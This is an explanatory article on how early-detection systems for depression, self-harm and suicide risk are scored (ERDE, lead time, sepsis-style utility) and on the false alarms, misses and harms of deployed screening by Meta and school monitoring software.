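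The most promising addition for timing is a set of labelled sentences. From 2023 to 2025, assessors judged whether individual sentences from Reddit users gave information about each of the 21 symptoms in Beck's Depression Inventory. In 2025 the three assessors were a person with professional training in psychology and two computer scientists. They evidently found it easier to agree on suicidal thoughts than on indecisiveness. At least two of them accepted 377 sentences as relevant to suicidal thoughts, and all three accepted 300 of those. For indecisiveness, at least two accepted 139 sentences, and all three accepted 50 of those.

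The same method could date the first visible sign of illness in each at-risk user's history. The assessors would need a stricter rule, because the current one also accepts sentences that report the absence of a symptom, such as "I feel quite happy lately" for sadness. That date still wouldn't be the onset, since people can be ill for a long time before they write about it. But an alert soon after the first sign would count as prompt even if it came at the 300th thread, and an alert long before it would need explaining. For the 2025 test, assessors would have to read the histories of 102 depressed users, each only as far as the first clear sign.

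## Scores that measure from a dated event

ERDE and latency count forward from the first writing in the data. If researchers know the date of an event, such as a suicide attempt, they can count back from it instead. *Lead time* is the interval between an alert and the event it warns of. Most social-media collections have no such date, but a few research groups have built tests that use one.

### One alert, two crises

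Suppose system A alerts on a user at the 20th post, and the user has a crisis around the 22nd. System B also alerts at the 20th post, but its user's crisis comes at the 400th. System C alerts on a third user at the 395th post, and that user's crisis also comes at the 400th. The table converts posts to days at about one post a day, the average pace of the self-harm users in the 2021 eRisk data.

| System | Alert | Crisis | ERDE5 cost | ERDE50 cost | Lead time |
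|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Post 20 | Post 22 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2 posts, about 2 days |
| B | Post 20 | Post 400 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 380 posts, about 13 months |
| C | Post 395 | Post 400 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5 posts, about 5 days |

ERDE assigns A and B the same error because its formula doesn't include the date of the crisis. Under ERDE50, C's alert gets the same error as a miss, although it comes five days before the crisis.

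A score that simply rewarded longer lead times would rank B first, which is hard to defend. An alert 13 months before a crisis might reflect a lasting vulnerability or luck. If 10% of people who never have a crisis get an alert by their 20th post, a system that couldn't tell the two groups apart would also alert by then on about 10% of the people whose crisis came at their 400th post.

A lead-time score therefore needs a maximum lead time. It also needs a minimum, because two posts can be two days or ten minutes apart, and nobody can act on ten minutes' notice. With a window of 1 to 30 days before the crisis, A and C succeed and B is too early. If alerts are final, as in eRisk, B also can't alert again when the crisis is close.

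### Suicide attempts with known dates

The 2021 shared task at CLPsych used real dates of suicide attempts. *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment* (MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues, 2021) describes Twitter histories that people donated for research. Some donors had survived a suicide attempt, some had lost a relative to suicide and donated that person's data, and others wanted to help. A questionnaire asked for the dates of any attempts.

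Teams had to distinguish people who had attempted suicide from people who had not, using tweets from either the 30 days or the six months before the attempt. The organisers matched each person who had attempted suicide to a control user of the same gender who was within five years of their age and had a similar number of tweets. They took the control's tweets from the same calendar period, which prevents the kind of date leak that affected the 2017 eRisk data.

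The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | 30 days before | Six months before |
|---|---|---|
| Test users, half of whom had attempted suicide | 22 | 30 |
| Best run | UlyaLamia 1 | ScyLab 3 |
| Attempts it identified | 9 of 11 | 11 of 15 |
| Controls it flagged | 6 of 11 | 1 of 15 |
| F1 | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| F1 for flagging everybody | 0.667 | 0.667 |

In the 30-day task, only one of the 15 runs beat the score for flagging everybody. The six-month results were better, but the test was very small. Finding 11 of 15 people is compatible with a true detection rate from about 45% to 92%. One false alarm among 15 controls is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from almost zero to about 30%. Women made up 87% of the users and most users were under 30, so the results may not carry over to other groups.

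The organisers scored systems on F1, a variant of F1 that favours recall, the rates of correct and false alarms, and AUC. None of these metrics measures when an alert is raised. Each system received a person's tweets all at once, and both windows ran up to the attempt, so a correct answer could depend entirely on a tweet from the evening before it. The task tests whether tweets before an attempt differ from other people's tweets, but it can't show how much warning the tweets before an attempt give.

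MacAvaney and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Glen Coppersmith and others, with 418 people who had attempted suicide. The model did not perform significantly better on tweets from the last 90 days before the attempt than on tweets from the 90 days before that. This could mean that three months' warning is possible, or that the model identified people at lasting risk without predicting when a crisis would come. Running the same model on tweets from several years earlier would help to distinguish between these explanations. If its risk estimates were just as high for those tweets, an alert would be very little evidence that a crisis was coming in the next three months.

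How the data were filtered also matters for screening. Of 1,613 people in the collection who had attempted suicide, 250 had a dated attempt, earlier tweets and the details needed for matching. Only 97 of those 250 had tweeted in the six months before the attempt, and 68 in the last 30 days. For the other 182, a program monitoring public tweets would have had no new text to analyze in the final month.

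### Changes of mood inside a history

*Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) dates changes in mood, which are much easier to find than suicide attempts. A *switch* is a sudden change from positive to negative mood or the reverse, and an *escalation* is a gradual shift towards a more extreme mood. The team took 500 short histories from TalkLife, a peer-support network, each covering about two weeks around a change in how often the person posted. Three annotators marked the posts that belonged to each switch or escalation.

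Scoring each post separately gives a poor score to a system that finds the right change but places it one post late, even though the error hardly matters. Tsakalidis and colleagues therefore added two kinds of score.

The first uses a *tolerance window*, which counts a predicted post as correct if it lies within *w* posts of an annotated post with the same label. Each prediction can count only once. Precision and recall are then calculated as usual, but over posts instead of users.

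The second measures how well whole stretches match:

overlap = posts in both stretches / posts in either stretch.

The recall version of the score takes the best overlap between each annotated stretch and any predicted stretch, then averages these values, giving longer stretches more weight. The precision version does the same starting from the predicted stretches.

Suppose the annotators marked posts 20 to 24 as an escalation.

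| Posts the system marks | Precision and recall, exact posts | Precision and recall, *w* = 2 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 26 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 25 to 29 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 15 to 19 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The last two rows get equal scores, although one prediction comes just before the escalation and the other just after it. These scores measure how close a prediction is to the change and give no bonus for being early.

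The 2022 CLPsych task used the same scores on 255 Reddit histories, most of them about two months long. A few came from eRisk's self-harm data. *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task* (Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best team, UoS, had an F1 of 0.66 for posts in escalations and 0.38 for posts in switches. Its overlap scores for escalations were lower, at 0.37 for precision and 0.45 for recall, so it often found the right posts without finding where the change began and ended. Another team, BLUE, made few predictions for switches. They fitted quite well, with an overlap precision of 0.50, but the team missed nearly all the other switches, so its recall was 0.03.

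UoS's system processed each history in both directions, so it could use later posts to label earlier ones. The annotators also saw the complete history. A live system would have only the posts published so far. The organisers could turn the task into an early-detection test by releasing one post at a time and measuring the delay from the first post of each escalation to the alert.

They would also have to decide which changes should trigger an alert. A person who complains about a useless day and then announces a new job has had a mood switch that needs no intervention. The 2022 task had a second part on suicide risk, and the two teams that used their mood-change predictions in it gained little or nothing.

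The dates are also uncertain. In the TalkLife data, all three annotators agreed on only 8% of the posts that any of them had assigned to a switch, and at least two agreed on 30%. The one native English speaker marked almost twice as many switches as either of the others. In 2022, with four annotators, at least three agreed on 26%, and a post got the label even if they split two to two.

### The sepsis utility function

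Hospital researchers have a better-defined event to work with in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The designers of a 2019 sepsis competition also had to score early, late and false alerts, and they did it quite differently from eRisk. The comparison covers only the scoring, because results from intensive care don't show how well a program can judge mental health from posts.

Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, define onset from two times in the patient's record: when staff first suspected infection, inferred from orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, and when a standard score of organ failure rose by two points within 24 hours. Onset is the earlier of the two, if the organ failure came no more than 24 hours before the suspicion or 12 hours after it. If staff took cultures at 10:00 and the score rose by two points at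 14:00, onset was at 10:00.

A system predicts "sepsis" or "no sepsis" for every hour of a patient's stay, and each prediction earns or loses points.

| Patient and hour | "Sepsis" | "No sepsis" |
|---|---|---|
| Septic, more than 12 hours before onset | Small penalty | 0 |
| Septic, 12 to 6 hours before onset | Reward, highest at 6 hours | 0 |
| Septic, 6 hours before to 3 hours after onset | Shrinking reward | Growing penalty |
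| Never septic, any hour | Small penalty | 0 |

A manuscript version of *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (2019) plots a maximum reward of 1 for an hour with a well-timed alert and a maximum penalty of 2 for an hour in which a needed alert is missing.

The points for all hours and patients add up to a total, U, which the organisers rescale:

normalised utility = (U − U_silent) / (U_best − U_silent).

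U_silent is the total for a system that never predicts sepsis, and U_best is the highest possible total. The silent system therefore always scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1. A negative score means that a system did worse than the silent one, whereas readers of ERDE have to work this out from the prevalence.

Hourly scoring also lets a system revise its predictions. It can withdraw a false alarm and lose points only for the hours the alarm lasted, or predict sepsis too early and still earn most of the reward later. System B in the example above would have had another chance to earn points near the 400th post.

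The best systems were far from perfect. *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* reports that the top five scores on data from two hospital systems ranged from 0.40 to 0.43. Another team scored 0.522 on the public data and 0.364 on a hidden dataset from a third hospital.

Teams had no training data from the third hospital. When Reyna and colleagues ranked the algorithms by AUC, the order there was nearly the same as at the first hospital, with a rank correlation of 0.94. When they ranked them by utility, the correlation was −0.03, so an algorithm's rank at the first hospital did not predict its rank at the third. Unlike AUC, utility depends on when an estimate crosses the alert threshold. Perhaps the algorithms still ordered the patients well but their thresholds no longer suited the data. If the same holds for social media, a service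 would have to retune its alert rule on its own users, even if the rule had worked well elsewhere.

Some medical evidence supports the sepsis window. Reyna and colleagues cite a study of septic shock in which each hour of delay was associated with a 3.6% to 9.9% increase in mortality. The exact limits of 12, 6 and 3 hours are still a judgement, and the organisers say a hospital could choose other times and values to fit its own priorities.

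Some researchers report lead time without converting it into a score. *Data-driven discovery of a novel sepsis pre-shock state predicts impending septic shock* reports a median early warning of seven hours, with 52% of alerts correct. A clinician can judge both figures directly, though the median again doesn't show how short the shortest warnings were.

### Detection time at a fixed false-alarm rate

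Lead time and detection time both improve when a system alerts more freely, so a comparison is fair only when the systems raise the same number of false alarms. Researchers who monitor disease outbreaks have long dealt with this problem. *EigenEvent* (2014) plots the days needed to detect a simulated outbreak against the number of false alarms per month. Each alert threshold gives one point on the curve, so a reader can pick a tolerable number of false alarms and see which method is fastest at that level. An alarm counts as true only if it comes within 14 days of the outbreak's start.

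The 2026 version of *Cogniscope*, a benchmark made of simulated people whose cognition declines, applies the idea to individuals. Alongside ERDE, it lists *time to detection*, the number of days from the simulated onset to the first positive prediction. It also specifies comparing systems at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. For the 1% comparison, a researcher would set each system's threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of the healthy cases, then apply that threshold to the declining users and count the days to detection.

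This avoids having to decide how many false alarms equal one miss. Someone still has to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, but a service can derive it from how many cases its staff can review. As with eRisk's latency, the comparison also has to include how many users the system never detects.

The effect of a false-alarm rate depends on whether it is measured per person or per day. If a system wrongly flags 1% of healthy people over the 200 days of the simulation, that is 2 people in 200. If it instead has a 1% chance of flagging each healthy person on each day, and the days are independent, 87% of them will get at least one false alarm.

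In the simulation, a simple detector found over 95% of users within ten days of the onset of mild impairment. That result uses a fixed threshold rather than one set to any of the three false-positive rates, and *Cogniscope* presents it as an upper bound because the simulated states are so easy to tell apart. The 2025 version of the paper shows why detection times should be reported with false-positive rates. Its average detection time was only 2.3 days, but its precision at day 50 was 0.43, so more than half of its alerts were wrong.

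Real data on suicide attempts are currently far too scarce for such a comparison. Even if a system raised no false alarms, a test would need about 300 controls to establish with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, and the larger CLPsych 2021 test had 15 controls.

### The price of a date

Dates of suicide attempts are also very private. In 2021 the CLPsych teams had to work inside a *data enclave*, a secure computer system without internet access, where staff reviewed everything that went in or out. Twenty-one teams signed up, but only five submitted results. The 2022 task used the enclave again, but a technical failure shortly before the deadline left several teams unable to run their code. The organisers therefore distributed the data outside the enclave, under the agreements the teams had already signed.

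All of these dates can be disputed. The attempt dates come from a questionnaire, which a relative sometimes filled in. The sepsis date depends partly on when staff ordered tests, so the same alert can look earlier at a hospital that orders them later. A mental-health test that counted back from a hospital admission would have a similar problem, because admission depends on access to care as well as on illness.

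The choice of window determines which alerts count as good. A crisis line might care about the next 48 hours, while a clinic with a two-month waiting list needs more notice. The same set of alerts could therefore rank first for the crisis line and last for the clinic. Publishing the share of events that had an alert 1 to 7, 8 to 30 and 31 to 180 days beforehand would let each service apply its own window.

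If an alert in live use brings help and the person never attempts suicide, there is no event to count back from, and the alert counts as a false alarm. This problem is mostly absent from old data.

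## What screening in use shows about false alarms and missed people

In an eRisk test, about one user in ten is at risk and an alert has no consequences. When a service screens for suicide risk, a far smaller share of people are at risk, and someone has to act on each alert. Schools and social-media companies already run such systems, and hospital researchers have tested similar ones on millions of patient records. Their results show how well the scores' assumptions hold outside eRisk tests.

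### One system at four levels of risk

HIT-SCIR's run 4, which had the best F1 in the 2025 depression test, flagged 94% of the depressed users and about 3.6% of the controls. The table applies those rates to groups of 10,000 people.

| Share at risk | People at risk | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right | False alarms that equal one miss, if c_fp follows prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
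| 11.2% | 1,120 | 1,053 | 320 | 77% | 9 |
| 2% | 200 | 188 | 353 | 35% | 50 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 47 | 358 | 12% | 200 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 360 | 0.3% | 10,000 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row. Precision collapses because there are fewer people to find.

The first row is the 2025 test. The other three match yearly suicide rates that Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) take from the literature in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*: 2% after hospital treatment for self-harm, 0.5% after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, and 0.01% in the general population. Even the 0.5% row describes a group at unusually high risk. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) point out in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* that the risk of dying by suicide is below 1% in most populations. Depression is much more common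 than suicide, so a system that screens for it would lose less precision.

ERDE would not show the collapse. At a prevalence of 0.5%, ignoring penalties for late alerts, the three misses add 3 to the total penalty and the 358 false alarms add 0.005 each, or 1.8 together. The average over 10,000 people is 0.0005, a tenth of the 0.005 for never alerting. Dividing ERDE by the prevalence, which makes different years comparable, gives 0.096, against 0.092 for the same system at 11.2%. The system therefore scores about equally well in both groups, although seven out of eight alerts are false in the 0.5% group.

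If staff have time to follow up only 100 of the 405 alerts at 0.5%, and choose them at random, they will reach about 12 of the 50 people at risk. The service's recall is then 23%, although the system's is still 94%. Working down a ranked list would help, but how much depends on the ranking. Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies AI ethics at the research organisation RAND, makes a similar point about schools in an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press (AP), summarised in Newsday. He says that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors.

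### Suicide prediction from health records

The table assumes that both rates would stay the same in a new population, but clinical research gives reasons to expect worse rates. Spittal and colleagues pooled the results of 53 studies that used machine-learning models to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records, insurance claims and national registries. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases.

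| Outcome and study design | AUC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 9% | 16% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 5% | 17% |
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 5% | 6% |

In a *case-control* study, researchers choose people who had the outcome and a comparison group who did not. In a *cohort* study, they take everyone in a population and see who has the outcome. For self-harm, the models scored much better in case-control studies. Stricter alert thresholds could explain part of the lower recall in the cohort studies, but AUC was also lower, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. Spittal and colleagues calculated precision for both designs using the yearly rates in the cohort studies, which were 2.1% for self-harm and 0.7% for suicide.

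The eRisk organisers gather at-risk users and controls separately, as in a case-control study, so a similar drop is plausible when a system moves from eRisk to a real population. If a system with 46% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate screened 10,000 people at 0.5% prevalence, it would find 23 of the 50 people at risk and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

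Dividing recall by the false-alarm rate gives the *positive likelihood ratio*, which measures how much an alert raises the odds that a person is at risk. It was between 6.5 and 9.9 in the pooled studies and is about 26 for HIT-SCIR's run. But HIT-SCIR's system recognised people who at some point stated a diagnosis of depression, which is easier than predicting an event that hasn't happened yet. Its higher ratio therefore doesn't show that Reddit posts predict suicide better than health records do.

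Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than the older questionnaires that clinical guidelines already advise against using for these purposes. The models met one of 12 accepted principles for a screening programme and partly met another. The evidence is weak, with only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias, but the conclusion agrees with an earlier synthesis, *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, which estimates that such models would predict fewer than half of all suicides. In a subsample of cohort studies, 34 of every 35 predictions of suicide were likely to be false.

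Some researchers are still trying to make the models useful by testing existing ones on new patients instead of building more. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* reports that only 5% of the studies that developed a model properly evaluated both its ranking of patients and its *calibration*, compared with 28% of the studies that tested an existing model on new data. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 2% of the people given a 2% risk go on to have the outcome. One of the newest tests, *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model* (Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026), applied a tool built on Swedish registers to people treated for self-harm at a large English hospital.

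A social-media screening system would need the same kind of check on its own users. Recalibration can make a system's probabilities more accurate, so that staff know an alert means a 5% risk rather than 50%. But it doesn't change how the system ranks patients by risk, so it can't make a rare event easier to pick out.

### Meta's alerts to parents and emergency services

Of the deployed systems in this section, Instagram's notices to parents are the most similar to the alert rules in eRisk, because they depend on repeated behaviour. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), the app notifies a parent when a teenager tries "a few searches within a short period of time". The searches that count include the words "suicide" and "self-harm", phrases that promote either, and phrases suggesting the teenager wants to harm themselves. Meta doesn't give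 the number of searches or the length of the period. It says it chose the threshold after analysing search behaviour and consulting its own advisory group.

The notices began in four English-speaking countries and became available worldwide on 13 August 2026. *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches* (Broderick, 2026) reports that by late October they also covered searches on Facebook. The notices go only to parents who have set up the supervision tools, so the rule can't help a teenager whose parents haven't.

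The rule resembles the requirement for three positive readings in a row, except that it counts searches within a period of time. Several searches in one evening could trigger a notice, but the same number spread over a year presumably would not. ERDE would score this rule badly whenever the first such search followed a long history of other activity, even if the parent got the notice the same day.

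In July 2026, Meta extended the notices to teenagers' conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) explains that a separate AI system flags worrying chats and a person reviews each one before a notice goes out. Meta notifies the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The announcement doesn't specify whether the system assesses single messages or whole conversations, so it isn't clear whether this is sequential detection.

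Meta alerts emergency services when a public post suggests a credible risk of suicide, and it is building the same option for chats with Meta AI. The company counted more than 19,000 referrals for public posts worldwide in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many of those people were in danger, how many got help in time, or how many others Meta overlooked.

All of this comes from Meta, which has published no accuracy figures for any of these alerts. In both announcements, the company accepts that some parents will get a notice without real cause. It also says that too many needless notices could make all of them less useful. ERDE does not account for that effect because it gives every false alarm the same penalty, even though a parent who has dismissed four notices may not open the fifth.

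Andy Burrows, head of the British suicide-prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, objects to the notices for another reason. In Rayo's *London charity criticises Instagram's new parent alerts*, he says they would leave parents "panicked and ill-prepared" for the conversation that follows. Meta does attach expert advice to each notice, and it could survey parents to find out whether they read the advice and whether it helps.

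### School software: many alerts, few known outcomes

American schools have monitored students' writing for longer and on a large scale. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 companies that sell such monitoring and studied their websites. A school typically gives the company access to students' accounts or devices, software scans what students write or look up, and school staff receive the flagged text with the student's name. Ten of the companies said they used AI to flag activity, and 12 said they monitored students around the clock. Only six described a human team that reviews the flags, and two said their own staff respond to a crisis.

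The companies rarely publish error rates, so most of the numbers come from districts. Reporters obtained the figures below for Gaggle, one of the most widely used products. The Lawrence and Polk County figures come from an AP report, *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). The Vancouver count comes from the AP and Seattle Times investigation, reproduced in Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*.

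| District | Alerts | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 in ten months | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years, among more than 100,000 students | 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases |
| Vancouver, Washington | Nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrolment | Not known overall |

In Lawrence, a little over a third of the alerts were worth attention, which is close to the precision in the 2% row of the earlier table, but the two figures measure different things. The district counted incidents rather than students, and the software also looks for violence and nudity. School officials judged the alerts, and an alert only had to be more than a "nonissue" to count, a much lower bar than "at risk of suicide". Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms, and the district later changed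 the settings to reduce them.

Polk County's figure works out at roughly one alert a year for every 800 students, while Vancouver's software flagged one student in ten. Differences in students' mental health can't plausibly explain an 80-fold gap. Polk County's count covers only alerts that reached the school safety programme, and staff may have dealt with many others first. Comparing districts would require a shared definition of an alert.

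The three districts' figures leave out the students the software missed. RAND's essay *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) points out that no study has looked at how many at-risk students go unflagged, and that nobody documents how schools and police respond or what happens to the students. Without a count of missed students, recall, F1 and ERDE are unknown.

Most of the evidence of benefit is testimony. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and K-12 Dive reports that RAND also heard of some benefits in interviews with school staff and health care providers. These accounts deserve some weight, since a counsellor who reached a suicidal student in time would know it. But Newsday reports that no independent study has shown that the software measurably lowers suicide rates or violence. A fair test would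 compare similar districts with and without the software over several years, and it would need many students because suicides are rare.

### What an alert can do to the person flagged

The worst documented harm came from the response to an alert. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose offensive joke to classmates triggered a Gaggle alert. Police arrested her the same morning, and her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. The alert concerned violence, not suicide. Gaggle's chief executive says the school misused the product and that an alert should prompt help before the police become involved.

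Mental-health alerts can also lead to forced evaluations. The 72 cases in Polk County, about one for every seven alerts, fell under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of a person who may be dangerous to themselves or others. Some of those evaluations may have saved a life and others may have been needless, but the published figures don't separate them. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic rather than helpful.

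A correct alert can also do harm. When schools in Durham, North Carolina, tried the Gaggle software, an alert about self-harm led to a student being outed to their family, according to a local LGBTQ+ advocate cited by Newsday. The student may well have needed help. Another student described losing trust in teachers, and the school board stopped using the software. Under ERDE, a correct and early alert receives no penalty, regardless of what it reveals about the person or to whom.

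Monitoring also creates records that can leak. In reply to a records request, Vancouver's schools accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, some about suicide attempts. At least six students had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender.

Being flagged may make people harder to help later. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, cite research in which young people said fear of hospitalisation was one reason they didn't tell their parents about suicidal thoughts. They warn that when disclosure goes badly, it can raise a young person's risk and make them less likely to disclose again. If students learn that writing about wanting to die brings the police, some will stop doing it, and a system that reads posts will miss those students. The shared-task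 scores can't measure this effect, because the users in those tests wrote everything before any system read it.

### How parents, students and experts see it

Burke and colleagues surveyed parents within two weeks of an alert from MMGuardian, a paid app that scans a child's messages, searches and social media. Of the 217 parents in the analysis, 32% first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk of suicide or self-harm. About 72% said the alert had a positive effect on their closeness with the child, and parents commonly responded by saying "I love you" and asking questions. Many also felt nervous or sad, or blamed themselves.

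These results are the best evidence that an alert can start a useful conversation, but the sample favours good outcomes. The parents had chosen to pay for monitoring and answer a survey. The study left out another 73 parents who completed most of the questions but had felt no concern after reading the alert. MMGuardian sets its alerts to be very sensitive, so they can pick up slang or a message about somebody else, and no outsider has validated them. The study also didn't survey the children, who might describe the conversation differently.

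O'Daffer and colleagues cite research in which most parents, teachers and administrators supported online surveillance to detect students at risk of harming themselves or others, while students had mixed attitudes. Natasha Torkzaban, who attended school in Lawrence, said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". She and other students have sued the district.

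For *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"*, Ma, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 researchers, practitioners and industry professionals about a dashboard that would show teenagers the risks in their own messages. The interviewees watched a video of it with invented data. The dashboard detects sexual solicitation and cyberbullying, not suicide risk, so their comments apply only indirectly here, although one practitioner wanted it to detect suicidal thoughts too.

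Several of the objections would also apply here. A business owner pointed out that "I just wanna die" can be a plan or the way some teenagers talk. Waiting for more posts can't solve this problem, because somebody who uses the phrase casually will keep using it. Another worried about the opposite error, that teenagers who could correct the labels themselves might dismiss a real danger as teasing by a friend.

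Practitioners also told Ma and colleagues that detection without meaningful help amounts to "policing" teenagers. The paper recommends judging such systems by how often they resolve a problem instead of how often they detect one. A resolution rate would be far harder to measure than F1, because someone would have to follow each flagged person and decide what counts as resolved. But a service whose correct alerts went unread would score poorly on it.

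### Late alerts and people who never get one

Neither Meta's announcements nor the districts' figures include the time between the first sign of risk and the alert. Hospital data give some idea of how much a delay can matter. Spittal and colleagues cite estimates that 6.5% of people discharged from psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, and 2.1% within four weeks. A system that took four weeks to recognise these patients would therefore be too late for nearly a third of those who harm themselves that year.

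HIT-SCIR's run 4 also typically took about a month to raise an alert, which hardly affected its ERDE50 or speed score. The Reddit users were not newly discharged hospital patients, so the comparison cannot be used to estimate how many of them came to harm. But it does show that a delay with little effect on either score can be serious in a group whose risk is highest at the start.

Predicting over a shorter window also makes a larger share of alerts false, because fewer people have the event in that time. A model with a positive likelihood ratio of 20, twice that of the models in the review, would be right in 58% of its alerts when predicting self-harm within a year of psychiatric discharge, but in only 30% when predicting it within four weeks. A crisis service concerned with the next 48 hours should expect an even lower percentage.

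The scores measure delay only up to the alert, so they leave out the time before somebody reads it. That time can be short. A student in West Palm Beach told Lurye that two students were taken away about five minutes after typing something threatening about a teacher. At other schools, an alert may reach a staff member's phone in the middle of the night. Gaggle told reporters that its screenshots must be viewable without a login for the first 72 hours so that staff can respond quickly. According to Newsday, the company began requiring a login after 72 hours once it learned that reporters had received the Vancouver documents.

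People who never get an alert can also lose help they would otherwise have had. In the cohort studies, the models classed as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Spittal and colleagues worry that risk assessment can be falsely reassuring and can distract hospitals from seeing every self-harm patient promptly. If staff assume that a person without an alert needs no help, a miss leaves that person worse off than if the hospital had no system. ERDE applies the same penalty to a miss whether or not the person loses help because of it.

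Screening may also be most likely to miss the people in most danger. A youth advocate in the study by Ma and colleagues suggested that teenagers in high-risk situations might be the least willing to hand over their messages. If so, recall measured on volunteers would overstate the recall of any service that depends on consent.

### When a sensitive early flag makes sense

At a prevalence of 0.5%, the system in the first table raises 7.6 false alarms for each correct alert. It does more good than harm only if a correct alert helps the person more than 7.6 times as much as a false one hurts somebody else. A police visit is unlikely to meet that condition, but a message offering a helpline number easily could, since most people who don't need it will lose only a few seconds. How heavily to penalize a false alarm therefore depends on the response, and one system might reasonably use a low threshold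 for offering help and a much higher one for contacting anybody else.

Instagram already works roughly this way. Meta says it blocks searches clearly associated with suicide or self-harm and shows helplines and other resources instead. It notifies parents only after repeated searches. The first response is immediate, and because it requires no judgement about the person, it can hardly be a false alarm.

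*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that asks students whether it has understood them correctly when its software detects any mention of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. If the student confirms a severe issue, the chatbot asks about severity, directs them to a crisis line, helps them write a safety plan and notifies the school. If the student says no, a clinical team member reads the chat within 24 hours. The chatbot reacts to single messages, so it isn't an example of sequential detection, but an eRisk-style system could add the same confirmation step. The student's answer provides new evidence, which could keep many false alarms from reaching a school office.

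Ma and colleagues similarly recommend grading the response, with a prompt to reflect for minor risks and direct links to crisis lines for severe ones, and they would let teenagers choose in advance how much support they want. A simulation discussed by Spittal and colleagues gives some economic support for matching the response to the quality of the test. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the test found at least 17% of cases, while cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more intensive, needed a test that found 36%. Spittal and colleagues note that such a test would still miss most of the people who could have benefited.

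Chele Pierce, a school counsellor in Vancouver, values even minor alerts because they give her a reason to meet students she might otherwise not meet. This is a good argument where the counsellor has time and the student finds the visit harmless. It is weaker where one student in ten gets flagged, and it fails if the alert also goes to a parent the student has reason to fear. Even a minor alert can be dangerous in such a family, and the software usually can't identify those families.

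The most serious objection to sensitive flags is that mild help might not require them. For people treated in hospital after self-harm, Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing every patient's needs and offering effective aftercare without first sorting them by risk. On a social network, the equivalent would be making support easy for everyone to find. An early flag is useful only if it gets help to people who would not have looked for it. A trial could measure this by sending the same message to a random selection of flagged users and comparing how many of them get help with how many of the other flagged users do.
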